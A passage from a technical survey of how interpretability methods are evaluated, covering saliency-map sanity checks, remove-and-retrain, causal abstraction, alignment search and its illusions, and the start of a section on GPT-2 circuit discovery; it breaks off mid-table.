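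*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made this comparison and concluded that people can't tell by looking at a map whether it depends on the model. The paper proposed two tests for checking whether it does.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test compares a trained network's map for an image with its map for the same image after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that barely changes cannot be showing what it learned. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers progressively, from the output towards the input, and compared maps at each stage. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact.

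The second test compares the trained network with another of the same design, trained on the same images with shuffled labels. In these experiments, the second network memorised the shuffled labels well enough to reach over 95% accuracy on its training images, but it can only guess on new ones. If the explanation for a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, that explanation could not have been about the relationship between scans and diagnoses.

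Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are. Adebayo and colleagues used rank correlation, which compares how two maps order the pixels by score, and calculated it for both the signed scores and their absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares images patch by patch, and a measure that compares the direction of edges.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM both passed. The plain gradient measures how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly, and Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from activations late in the network. Guided backpropagation failed. It calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the layers, which produces cleaner pictures. Its maps showed no change however many layers were random. The maps did change visibly when the labels were shuffled, but they still gave positive scores to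 most of a handwritten digit.

Whether Integrated Gradients passes the test depends on whether the researcher keeps the signs of its scores, and the principle behind the test does not determine which to do. With signs, the rank correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began. Without signs, the maps stayed similar to the originals, and the bird was still recognisable after several stages. The method multiplies a form of gradient by each pixel's difference from a baseline, usually black. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel therefore scores zero whatever the weights are, and the digit remains visible.

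### How the task affects the verdict

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accepted the principle but argued that the choice of images can determine the result. A standard image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A random network can preserve enough of the image for its map to highlight the digit, as the trained network's map should. The maps then agree because there is only one thing to highlight, so their agreement is not evidence for or against the method. Many ImageNet photographs may have the same problem because they show a single object in the centre.

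Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image than a network with random weights. In one task, half of the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to identify which ones. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while the random network's maps covered both objects. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed these tests.

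This is good evidence against the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. It is less reassuring for someone explaining a photo classifier, because on ordinary photographs the method can still produce nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld also relied mainly on example maps, although they had designed the tasks and so knew what a correct map should highlight. They concluded that, when applied carefully, the test may be so easy to pass that it doesn't help anyone choose between methods.

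### Noise and leftover structure

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began with a conflict between randomisation tests and another way of evaluating saliency maps. For 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the patches that each method scored highest with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did much better on this test than the gradient and Integrated Gradients, although they had done worse under randomisation. Binder and four of his co-authors helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the result, but much of their explanation for the conflict is mathematical and readers can check it.

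Part of the explanation is that the similarity measures reward noise. For matching patches A and B of two maps, SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that ignored the network and returned random numbers would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so some of their success in 2018 may have had nothing to do with faithfulness.

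Randomising from the output downwards also leaves much of the network intact. At an intermediate stage, the network has trained lower layers φ followed by random upper layers g, and its output is g(φ(x)). If φ does not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no choice of g can make the output depend on the lake. A faithful map must then give the lake a score of zero both before and after randomisation.

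Regions that strongly activate φ also tend to stay influential after randomisation. Binder and colleagues derived the probability that a group of small activations, multiplied by random weights, contributes as much to a neuron as a group of large ones. If the groups are the same size and the large activations are at least ten times the small ones, their formula puts this probability at about 3% at most. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer can leave even the output largely the same.

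These effects can make an exactly correct map fail a randomisation test. Suppose the lower layers of a network respond to a golf ball and a flag but not to grass or a lake. The upper part multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so each region's contribution to the output is known exactly.

| Region | Activation | Trained weight | Contribution | Random weight | New contribution |
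|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 4 | 1 | 4 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Flag | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Grass | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Lake | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

1. A sound method reports the contributions, which are (4, 2, 0, 0) before randomisation and (−2, 4, 0, 0) afterwards.
2. The researcher drops the signs, as people often do when displaying saliency maps, and compares (4, 2, 0, 0) with (2, 4, 0, 0). The correlation is 0.64.
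3. If the researcher requires a correlation below 0.5, the method fails, although it was right about both networks.
4. A method that returned new random numbers each time would have an average correlation of about zero, so it would usually pass.

Keeping the signs would lower the correlation to −0.21 and reverse the conclusion. Randomising the lower layers as well would change which regions are active, removing the main reason the two maps agree.

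Binder and colleagues still accept that changing a model's weights should change its explanations. They recommend using the similarity score only to check whether randomisation has any effect on a map, not to rank methods that pass. Researchers found these problems through specially designed tasks and a competing test, not from the scores. This is a reason not to treat randomisation as the common standard.

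### The revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One, a "smooth" version, adds noise to the input many times and averages the resulting maps before comparing the trained and randomised networks. Averaging removes much of the noise in the maps themselves, which had helped gradient methods in the original test. With 50 noisy copies per image, gradient methods scored clearly worse, while guided backpropagation's score hardly changed. The largest gap in similarity between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

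The "efficient" version drops the comparison between maps. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

q = [ξ(ê) − ξ(e)] / ξ(e),

where e is the original map, ê is the map for the random network, and ξ is the entropy of the scores, which is high when they are spread evenly over many values. A faithful map should become more disordered when the model does, so q should be positive. This version ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient methods, the opposite of the 2018 result. It also gave random maps lower scores than the original test did, though in some settings it still ranked them above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

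Hedström and colleagues then checked how reliable the tests were. A reliable test should give stable results after a tiny disturbance of the input or the network, and different results after a severe one. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69. In each of the 16 comparisons, at least one revised version scored higher, although often by less than the margin of error, and no revised version scored above 0.74.

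Every attribution method in this study, including guided backpropagation, met the yes-or-no standard that Binder and colleagues recommend. The standard may still detect a method that ignores the model completely, but it did not help in choosing among these ten.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Passing a randomisation test shows that a map depends on the model, but not that the highlighted pixels matter. A more direct check is to delete those pixels and see whether the classifier gets worse. As with SHAP's missing features, deleting pixels can create unrealistic inputs, so the classifier may fail because of the grey holes in the picture rather than the loss of important information.

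*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) deals with this through a procedure called remove and retrain (ROAR). ROAR replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The further accuracy falls, the better the saliency method is at finding informative pixels. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of saliency methods on three image collections, training five networks for each condition.

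An ordinary network had 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet. When 90% of the pixels were removed at random, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images' unfamiliar appearance.

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of an image, did not help. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random choice. One squares the scores before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance. The plain gradient had passed the randomisation tests, so a method can depend on the model and still be poor at finding the most informative pixels.

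ROAR also has limitations. If two parts of an image carry the same information, deleting one may not reduce accuracy. The retrained network also differs from the one the map was meant to explain, and may learn to use pixels that the original ignored. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias in ROAR scores related to how blurry the maps are. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so part of that success may reflect the shape of the maps.

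### Metrics that disagree

Retraining a network for every method takes more compute than most researchers have, so they instead use faithfulness metrics that delete pixels and query the original model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) examined whether such metrics agree, using one small image classifier, four saliency methods and an edge detector for comparison.

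One metric deletes the most relevant pixels first, and if the map is good, the classifier's confidence should fall quickly. Another deletes the least relevant pixels first, and confidence should then fall slowly. The two metrics ranked the methods in roughly opposite orders, although they should favour the same ones. SHAP and the gradient multiplied by the input did best on the first metric. On the second, the edge detector was among the best and the gradient multiplied by the input came last.

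Tomsett and colleagues traced part of the reversal to how deleting pixels changes an image. Edge detectors give low scores to large blocks of uniform colour, and painting over those blocks removes little information. Painting the pixels along an edge with the average colour changes the edge's contrast but leaves it visible. Replacing pixels with random colours changed the rankings again. The metrics meant to judge SHAP therefore also depend on the choice of replacement value, which SHAP's users had disagreed about.

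The rankings also varied from image to image. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means chance agreement, the highest value for any metric was 0.48. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. A method's good average score is therefore weak evidence that its map for a particular image is right. Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration from a single model, but later work has found similar problems. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that ROAR and most metrics that avoid retraining rank methods inconsistently when the order of deletion changes. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) describes experiments in which some existing metrics could not distinguish real saliency maps from random selections of pixels.

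### What researchers now take the tests to show

Researchers still use weight randomisation widely, and have since used random networks as a comparison for causal abstraction and sparse autoencoders too. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, lists weight randomisation as one of many measures of fidelity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes both 2018 tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless for a practical task.

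The test works best for a narrow question. The maps in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) looked rather like the output of an edge detector, so the paper randomised the entire network and recalculated the maps for 100 images. The new maps had a correlation of only 0.28 with the originals, and the selected regions hardly overlapped. This is reasonable evidence that the maps are not just edge detection, and randomising every layer avoids the problem of leftover structure.

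*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues' criticism and calls the test a "complementary diagnostic tool". Yet it randomises only the last three layers and still describes the version of its method with the lowest similarity as performing "best", the kind of ranking Binder and colleagues had warned against.

Researchers increasingly report several faithfulness metrics and explain what each one assumes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, notes that deletion scores depend on the size of the deleted regions, what replaces them and which class's score the researcher tracks. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) combines deletion metrics with localisation metrics, which measure whether a map falls on the labelled object. But if a classifier relies on the background, a faithful map will score badly on localisation metrics.

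Even if these metrics agreed more closely, they might still not identify the maps that help people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that three common faithfulness metrics were poor predictors of how useful saliency maps were in practice. On ImageNet, none of the saliency methods improved on the baseline.

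## Causal abstraction as a common language for interventions

Saliency maps and attribution scores describe which parts of an input matter. To learn how a network gets from input to output, researchers intervene on its activations, for instance by activation patching, and by 2023 they had many techniques for doing so. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common language for these techniques. It started from the observation that causal facts about a neural network are easy to obtain. Anyone with access can read every weight and activation, change any of them exactly and rerun the network, which is impossible with a brain or an economy. The hard part is finding a simpler description that people can understand and that is still true of the network.

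In this framework, the simpler description is an algorithm with a few named variables. The algorithm abstracts the network if each variable corresponds to some part of the network's activations, and if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network. Researchers had used causal abstraction to relate detailed and coarse descriptions of weather patterns and human brains before it was applied to interpretability.

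### Swapping one comparison

The standard example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is four objects, a, b, c and d, and the correct answer is (a == b) == (c == d), which is True if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks whether a equals b, then whether c equals d, and compares the results.

A trained network could give the same answers as an algorithm but compute them differently. An interchange intervention tests for this by running the algorithm on one input, the base, while setting one variable to the value it has on another input, the source.

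| Run | a == b | c == d | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (1, 2, 2, 4) | False | False | True |
| Source input (6, 6, 3, 3) | True | True | True |
| Base input, with a == b taken from the source | True | False | False |

The researcher then makes the matching swap in the network. They record the activations thought to hold the first comparison while the network processes (6, 6, 3, 3), insert them while it processes (1, 2, 2, 4), and check whether the output is False. Both inputs give True on their own, so a network that outputs False after the swap is not just repeating its answer for (6, 6, 3, 3).

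Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. If the base and the source are the same input, a swap changes nothing, so IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that carries out this algorithm on triangles, squares and pentagons. Three shapes in four positions make 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs of a base and a source, and 531,441 combinations if each comparison comes from its own source. The network's output matched the algorithm's on every swap. Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this exactly, so for them IIA measures how closely the algorithm fits.

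### Distributed alignment search

Single neurons in a trained network seldom hold one variable each. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a network that checks whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Its two internal neurons store the inputs in a coordinate system tilted by 20°:

y₁ = x₁ cos 20° + x₂ sin 20°

y₂ = −x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The final step undoes the tilt and outputs 1 if the two values add up to 2. Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and a researcher wants to swap in the source's x₁. With that swap, the algorithm's inputs are both 1, so it outputs 1. But copying the source's value of neuron y₁ gives a total of about 1.77, so the network outputs 0 and fails the test, even though it stores x₁ perfectly. If the researcher undoes the tilt, copies the first coordinate and restores the tilt, the total is 2 and the network passes.

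Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and others introduced in 2023, finds a suitable rotation automatically.

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network and the number of coordinates each variable may occupy.
2. For each pair of inputs, the method rotates both sets of activations, copies the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotates back and runs the rest of the network.
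3. It compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the rotation to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. After many such adjustments, the researcher measures IIA on pairs that the method did not train on.

The rotation is one kind of alignment map, which can be any reversible function from activations to new coordinates. DAS trains the map to produce the same agreement that IIA then measures. A high IIA score therefore means that the search for a map succeeded, and critics later asked what else such a search could find.

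### Other methods in the same terms

Geiger and colleagues restate about ten interpretability methods as kinds of causal abstraction. One is causal mediation analysis, which asks how much of an input's effect passes through a particular set of neurons. Let Y(x) be the output for input x, and let Y(x, Z(x′)) be the output for x when the neurons Z have the activations they would have for x′. The second quantity is the result of an interchange intervention, or activation patch. If the input changes from x to x′, then:

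total effect = Y(x′) − Y(x)

direct effect = Y(x′) − Y(x, Z(x′))

indirect effect = Y(x′) − Y(x′, Z(x))

For example, suppose the output is 2x + 3Z, where Z is a neuron that copies x. Changing x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 5, of which 2 is direct and 3 passes through Z. If the direct effect were zero for every pair of inputs, Z would carry the whole effect, and the network would have a three-variable abstraction, a chain from the input to Z to the output. A mediation study therefore tests whether the network implements one very simple algorithm. The chain attaches no concept to Z, so the study can show that certain neurons matter without showing what they represent.

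Integrated Gradients is a less obvious case, because its inventors did not design it for causal analysis. It can score internal neurons as well as input features, and its scores always add up to the change from a baseline. The baseline is usually zero, but if it is the neurons' activations on a source input, the scores add up to the effect of a swap:

output after the swap = original output − sum of the scores

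Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that this is an inefficient way to calculate a swap. It is useful mainly for showing that using a zero baseline answers a different question from using a source baseline. SHAP's users had disagreed over the same kind of choice when deciding what should replace a missing feature.

Causal abstraction also covers the remaining methods. Concept erasure removes information about a concept from activations, and causal scrubbing replaces activations in ways that should not matter if a proposed explanation is right. Both count as forms of ablation, which the framework represents with a small model where two causes share one effect. Sparse autoencoders and DAS both translate activations into new coordinates, but only DAS starts from a variable the researcher has named. Activation steering changes activations to alter a model's behaviour, and the new values need not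 come from any real input.

Describing methods in terms of causal abstraction makes it easier to see how their evidence differs. LIME's fidelity score, for example, compares only outputs, so it can be described with just two variables, an input and the output it causes. Two networks with the same behaviour but different internals get the same explanation, so a good score is not evidence about mechanism. The framework also makes explicit three choices behind any faithfulness score: how to compare two results, which interventions to try, and how to summarise the comparisons. Researchers had used "activation patching" for different operations, and Geiger and colleagues proposed reserving the term for interchange interventions.

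They deliberately left open which alignment maps to allow. Requiring rotations would have built the linear representation hypothesis into the framework, and they thought an ideal framework should support "any and all decompositions" of a network. They expected experiments to reveal which decompositions were useful. Experiments can do this only if bad decompositions can fail the test, which later critics disputed.

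### The subspace illusion

The first major criticism came in 2023 from Aleksandar Makelov and three colleagues, including Geiger. They argued that patching a subspace (a chosen set of directions in the activations) can change a network's output in the expected way even if the network does not use that subspace for the task. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain this illusion in terms of two directions, one that separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, and another that affects the output but is dormant because it does not vary across real inputs.

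Suppose a network's activations include a disconnected number u, which is −1 for one kind of input and 1 for the other, and a dormant number w, which is always 0. Patching u alone has no effect because later layers don't use it. Patching w alone has no effect because its value is the same in both runs. But patching along the diagonal between them can change the output. Writing the activations as (u, w), the source (1, 0) and the base (−1, 0) differ by (2, 0), and the part of that difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this part to the base gives (0, 1), which changes the output because w is now 1.

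The patch uses information from one direction to activate another, a connection the network never makes itself. This makes the diagonal seem to hold a variable that controls the output, but the network may perform the task through a different pathway.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, again including Geiger, replied in 2024. Makelov's group had objected that the patch relies on the null space, the directions that later layers ignore. Wu's group answered that a sound explanation can have this property too. A direction that genuinely stores a feature in one layer need not be at right angles to the next layer's null space, so patching it will often move activations partly into that space. They also suggested that the illusions might be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a patch.

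The reply is persuasive about the definition, since a test that flags sound explanations as illusions is a poor test. But it does not show that the diagonal patch in the example is a good explanation. Researchers still needed another way to tell sound explanations from illusions.

### Why unrestricted maps fit any algorithm

The next criticism concerned the choice that Geiger and colleagues had left open. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if alignment maps can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task abstracts every network that solves it, under a few assumptions:

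- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that would make the network choose it without a tie.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
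- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random starting weights satisfy the second assumption with probability one, if rounding is ignored. Geiger and colleagues had pointed out that an abstraction fails if two inputs give the same activations where the algorithm needs different values, and the assumption rules this out.

The proof constructs a map that itself carries out the algorithm. A single real number can identify any input in a countable set, so the map can encode the whole input in every coordinate. Without an intervention, inverting the map restores the original activations, and the network gives its usual correct answer.

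A swap mixes coordinates from different inputs. In the equality example, the coordinate for the first comparison identifies (6, 6, 3, 3), while the others identify (1, 2, 2, 4). No single input produces this mixture, so the map can send it anywhere. The mixture is enough to determine that the algorithm's answer is False, and the map sends it to activations for which the network outputs False. Such activations always exist, and small changes to them don't change the output, so there are uncountably many. Only countably many mixtures need a destination, so each can have its own, which keeps the map reversible.

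In effect, the map is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to output the answer it receives. This requires storing numbers with unlimited precision, which no computer does. The theorem also does not show that anyone could learn such a map from data, so the experiments matter as much as the proof.

Sutter and colleagues first repeated the equality task with a small three-layer network. When they used rotations, the algorithm that computes both comparisons fitted much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, as in the original DAS experiments. When they used a flexible non-linear map, it fitted almost perfectly at every layer. The apparent evidence about where the network stored its comparisons therefore depended on the type of map. The most complex map reached over 80% IIA even on a network with random weights.

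They also tested Pythia language models on a task that requires identifying the recipient in a sentence. If a text introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the model should predict "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Only the two largest models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Non-linear maps nevertheless reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of all four sizes. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task, and these untrained models could not.

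Every type of map failed on a third equality algorithm, which copies the first object, with IIA staying at around 50%. The non-linear map could fit this algorithm to 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but with 1.28 million examples its accuracy did not exceed 55% even on the training data. The map guaranteed by the theorem was probably too complicated for the non-linear type to represent.

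A more important limit appeared when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences. The non-linear map then failed on a randomly initialised Pythia model but still reached perfect IIA on the fully trained one. The 100% result on the random model therefore seems to depend on the map memorising particular names.

Sutter and colleagues call the remaining problem a dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss information that the network stores in other ways, but if they allow any map, a perfect score means nothing. Natural language processing researchers had faced the same problem with probes and never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

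In the Pythia experiments, IIA for linear maps rose during training roughly in line with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues found this an appealing reason to trust linear maps more, but said they could not justify it formally. IIA for linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so these maps too may have been learning part of the task.

### Parasite features

In 2026, Sutter and colleagues showed that restricting the test to linear maps does not make it reliable. Their thought experiment starts with a language model that matches English verbs to their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". A direction in its activations controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. They add one neuron, which is −1 if the subject is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's behavior does not change.

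A false algorithm might use the subject's gender to decide the number of the verb, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". Nothing in the model works this way. Suppose that singular subjects have the value −0.5 along the number direction, and that the model chooses a plural verb when this value is above 0. In (gender, number) coordinates, the activations are then (−1, −0.5) for "the man" and (1, −0.5) for "the woman". Patching the diagonal component from "the woman" into "the man" adds (1, 1) to the activations for "the man", which gives (0, 0.5). The model now predicts "are", which matches the false algorithm's output.

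Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. The arithmetic is the same as in Makelov's illusion, but neither direction has to be dormant or disconnected. The model can use the number direction for real sentences and the gender direction to choose between "he" and "she", so that only the link between the two directions is false.

The general formula explains why linear maps make such links easily. When a researcher swaps one coordinate, the new activations are

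h_new = h_base + ⟨r, h_source − h_base⟩ w,

where r is the direction from which the map reads the difference between the inputs, w is the direction in which it writes the change, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, which measures how much of one vector lies along another. A rotation forces r and w to be the same. Other reversible linear maps only require ⟨r, w⟩ = 1. If the gender and number directions are at right angles, a map can therefore read gender alone and write gender plus λ times number, with λ as large as it likes.

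The theorem states when a suitable λ exists. Let R be the separation between the two groups of inputs along the direction that distinguishes them, and S the largest spread within either group. Let T be how far activations must lie along the controlling direction, on either side of zero, to guarantee an output. M is the furthest that any real activation lies along that direction, and G is the smallest distance between a real activation and the threshold. A swap between groups must always change the output, which requires λR > M + T. A swap within a group must never change it, which requires λS < G. Both are possible if

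G / S > (M + T) / R.

The groups must therefore be compact and far apart, which is common when a network represents a distinction clearly. The condition does not require the two directions to be related. Rotations cannot amplify the change, so they need the groups to be farther apart, but a second theorem shows that they can also find parasites.

The experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates all the activations, then applies a linear function to just two of the resulting coordinates. Sutter and colleagues first trained this map to make gender control verb number in Pythia-1B, using 400 pairs of sentences for training and 50 more for testing. It had a strong effect and clearly beat plain rotations. They then repeated the test on two other models, scoring each map by how much it changed the log odds between singular and plural verbs. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best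 scores were 2.83 for the new map and 2.03 for rotations, which correspond to changing the odds by factors of about 17 and 8. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did just as well, with 2.53 against 2.46. The new map scored 4.3 on genuine subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B.

Nobody would propose that gender controls verb number, so this parasite is harmless. The second experiment concerned an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed in a benchmark for interpretability methods. They suggested that language models might add two-digit numbers as people do, carrying a 1 if the last digits add up to 10 or more. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

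Rotations could not find such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B, although the model answers over 99% of these sums correctly. The slightly more flexible map found one at layer 20. This would ordinarily be good evidence that the model carries a 1. But Sutter and colleagues then used the same kind of map to look for a carry that changes the answer by each amount from 1 to 9. It succeeded every time, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible method of addition has a carry worth 7, so the original success is little evidence of how the model adds.

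They also deleted the two coordinates that the map had found. The model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, whereas deleting random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The coordinates are therefore largely unnecessary for addition, though the drop is slightly larger than expected by chance. As Sutter and colleagues note, networks can compensate for missing parts, which makes deletion an imperfect test.

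The case for calling the carry a parasite is strong but less clear than in the gender example. The definition requires the two directions to be "causally independent", a term left informal because it is hard to define inside a neural network. Gender and verb number are plainly unrelated in English, but carrying is related to a change of 10 in arithmetic, so the conclusion has to rest on the deletion test, the impossible carries and the geometry of the activations. The model may still represent a carry in some non-linear way that this map could not find.

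### Whether the framework hid these failures

The scores alone did not reveal the failures, since a random network reached 100% IIA and a false carry scored as well as a true one should. Researchers found the failures by testing null models and deliberately absurd algorithms, which the definition of causal abstraction does not require. The first DAS experiments and a 2024 benchmark of linguistic tasks had already found above-chance scores on some random models. As with SHAP, users shared a formula but still had to make a choice that could determine the result, in this case the choice of alignment map.

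On the other hand, the framework made it possible to prove what had been a vague worry. "This subspace represents gender" is too loose a claim to refute mathematically. In the framework, a claim takes the form "this algorithm abstracts this network under some map of this type", which is precise enough for Sutter and colleagues to prove that such claims are almost always true, and therefore nearly worthless as evidence, if the type of map is unrestricted. The framework's developers also took part in the criticism from the beginning, as Geiger's work with Makelov shows. The definitions made the failures provable, but the practice of treating high IIA as sufficient evidence probably delayed their discovery.

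The same definitions also help to separate parasites from failures of identifiability, where the evidence does not single out one explanation. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit one network, and that one algorithm can fit several parts of a network. A parasite can occur even when only one explanation fits, so finding a unique match would not rule out a parasite.

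### Repairs and the defenders' view

Defenders of causal abstraction can fairly say that none of these results refutes it. Matching an algorithm's behaviour under intervention is still necessary for an explanation to be faithful, so failing the test under a reasonable map counts against an algorithm. The 2025 theorem also describes an extreme form of overfitting, and its proof does not work for linear maps. By 2026, both critics and defenders, including Geiger, were stressing that explanations should be robust and generalise beyond the examples used to find them.

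Testing on new examples catches maps that memorise, as the experiment with new names showed, but it does not catch parasites. In another of the 2026 experiments, Sutter and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B reviews such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and trained a map to make the topic control the sentiment, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives that were absent from the map's training data. Swapping the topic still made the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other. The map generalised well because it had learned a real distinction between food and entertainment, but the model did not need that distinction to judge sentiment.

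Another proposed check is whether an intervention pushes activations into regions they don't normally occupy. In 2025, Satchel Grant and colleagues distinguished harmless departures of this kind from "pernicious" ones that activate hidden pathways. The check should catch dormant directions, but it is less reliable for parasites because the altered activations may look normal for a different input. For example, patching can move the activations for "the man" to where those for a plural subject would ordinarily be.

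The checks that worked best in the 2026 experiments were specific to the claim. One was to test whether the same map could fit nonsensical algorithms, such as one with a carry worth 7. This resembles the control tasks that language-processing researchers devised for probes in 2019. Another was to plot how the output changes across the map's two coordinates. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the parasites, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

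Networks may well store some variables in ways that rotations cannot isolate, so Sutter and colleagues encourage researchers to try more flexible maps when simple ones fail, provided that they check for parasites. These checks become more important as the maps become more flexible, but there is still no general definition of when two directions in a network are independent. For now, researchers have to argue for independence separately for each task.

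## Circuit discovery before and after a common benchmark

Causal abstraction starts from an algorithm and looks for it inside a network. In circuit discovery, researchers usually start with a behaviour, search for the components that produce it, and then work out what those components do. The most studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how this model identifies who is being given something, as when it predicts "Mary" after the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They called the task indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

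### The indirect object circuit

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the other name's logit from the correct name's. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

For each sentence they wrote a comparison sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names, so that it had no right answer. Their method, path patching, runs the model on the original sentence but replaces what one head sends along a chosen route with what it would send for the comparison sentence. If the logit difference falls, the route was carrying information the task needs. They worked backwards from the output:

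1. Patching each head's direct route to the output picked out three "name mover" heads, which attend to the correct name and copy it.
2. Patching the routes into the name movers picked out four heads that steer their attention away from the repeated name.
3. Patching the routes into those four heads picked out others that detect the repetition.

Together these heads list the names, drop any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, some of them unexpected. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads took over. Two other heads make the correct answer less likely.

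To score the circuit, they ran it alone, replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the comparison sentences. If F is the average logit difference, M the model and C the circuit, then

|F(M) − F(C)| = 3.56 − 3.10 = 0.46.

The circuit therefore recovers 3.10 / 3.56, or 87%, of the model's performance. This is its faithfulness score.

Wang and colleagues did not think the faithfulness score was enough. If a network did the same job through two separate pathways, a circuit containing only one could score perfectly and still be incomplete. They therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model and checked whether the two still matched. The two matched when the removed heads were random or made up a whole class. But when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as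 large as the model's original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup and opposing heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so faithfulness alone could not justify preferring the fuller circuit.

### Choices inside patching

"Patching" covers many procedures. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

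| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the units | Layers, attention heads, neurons or dictionary entries |
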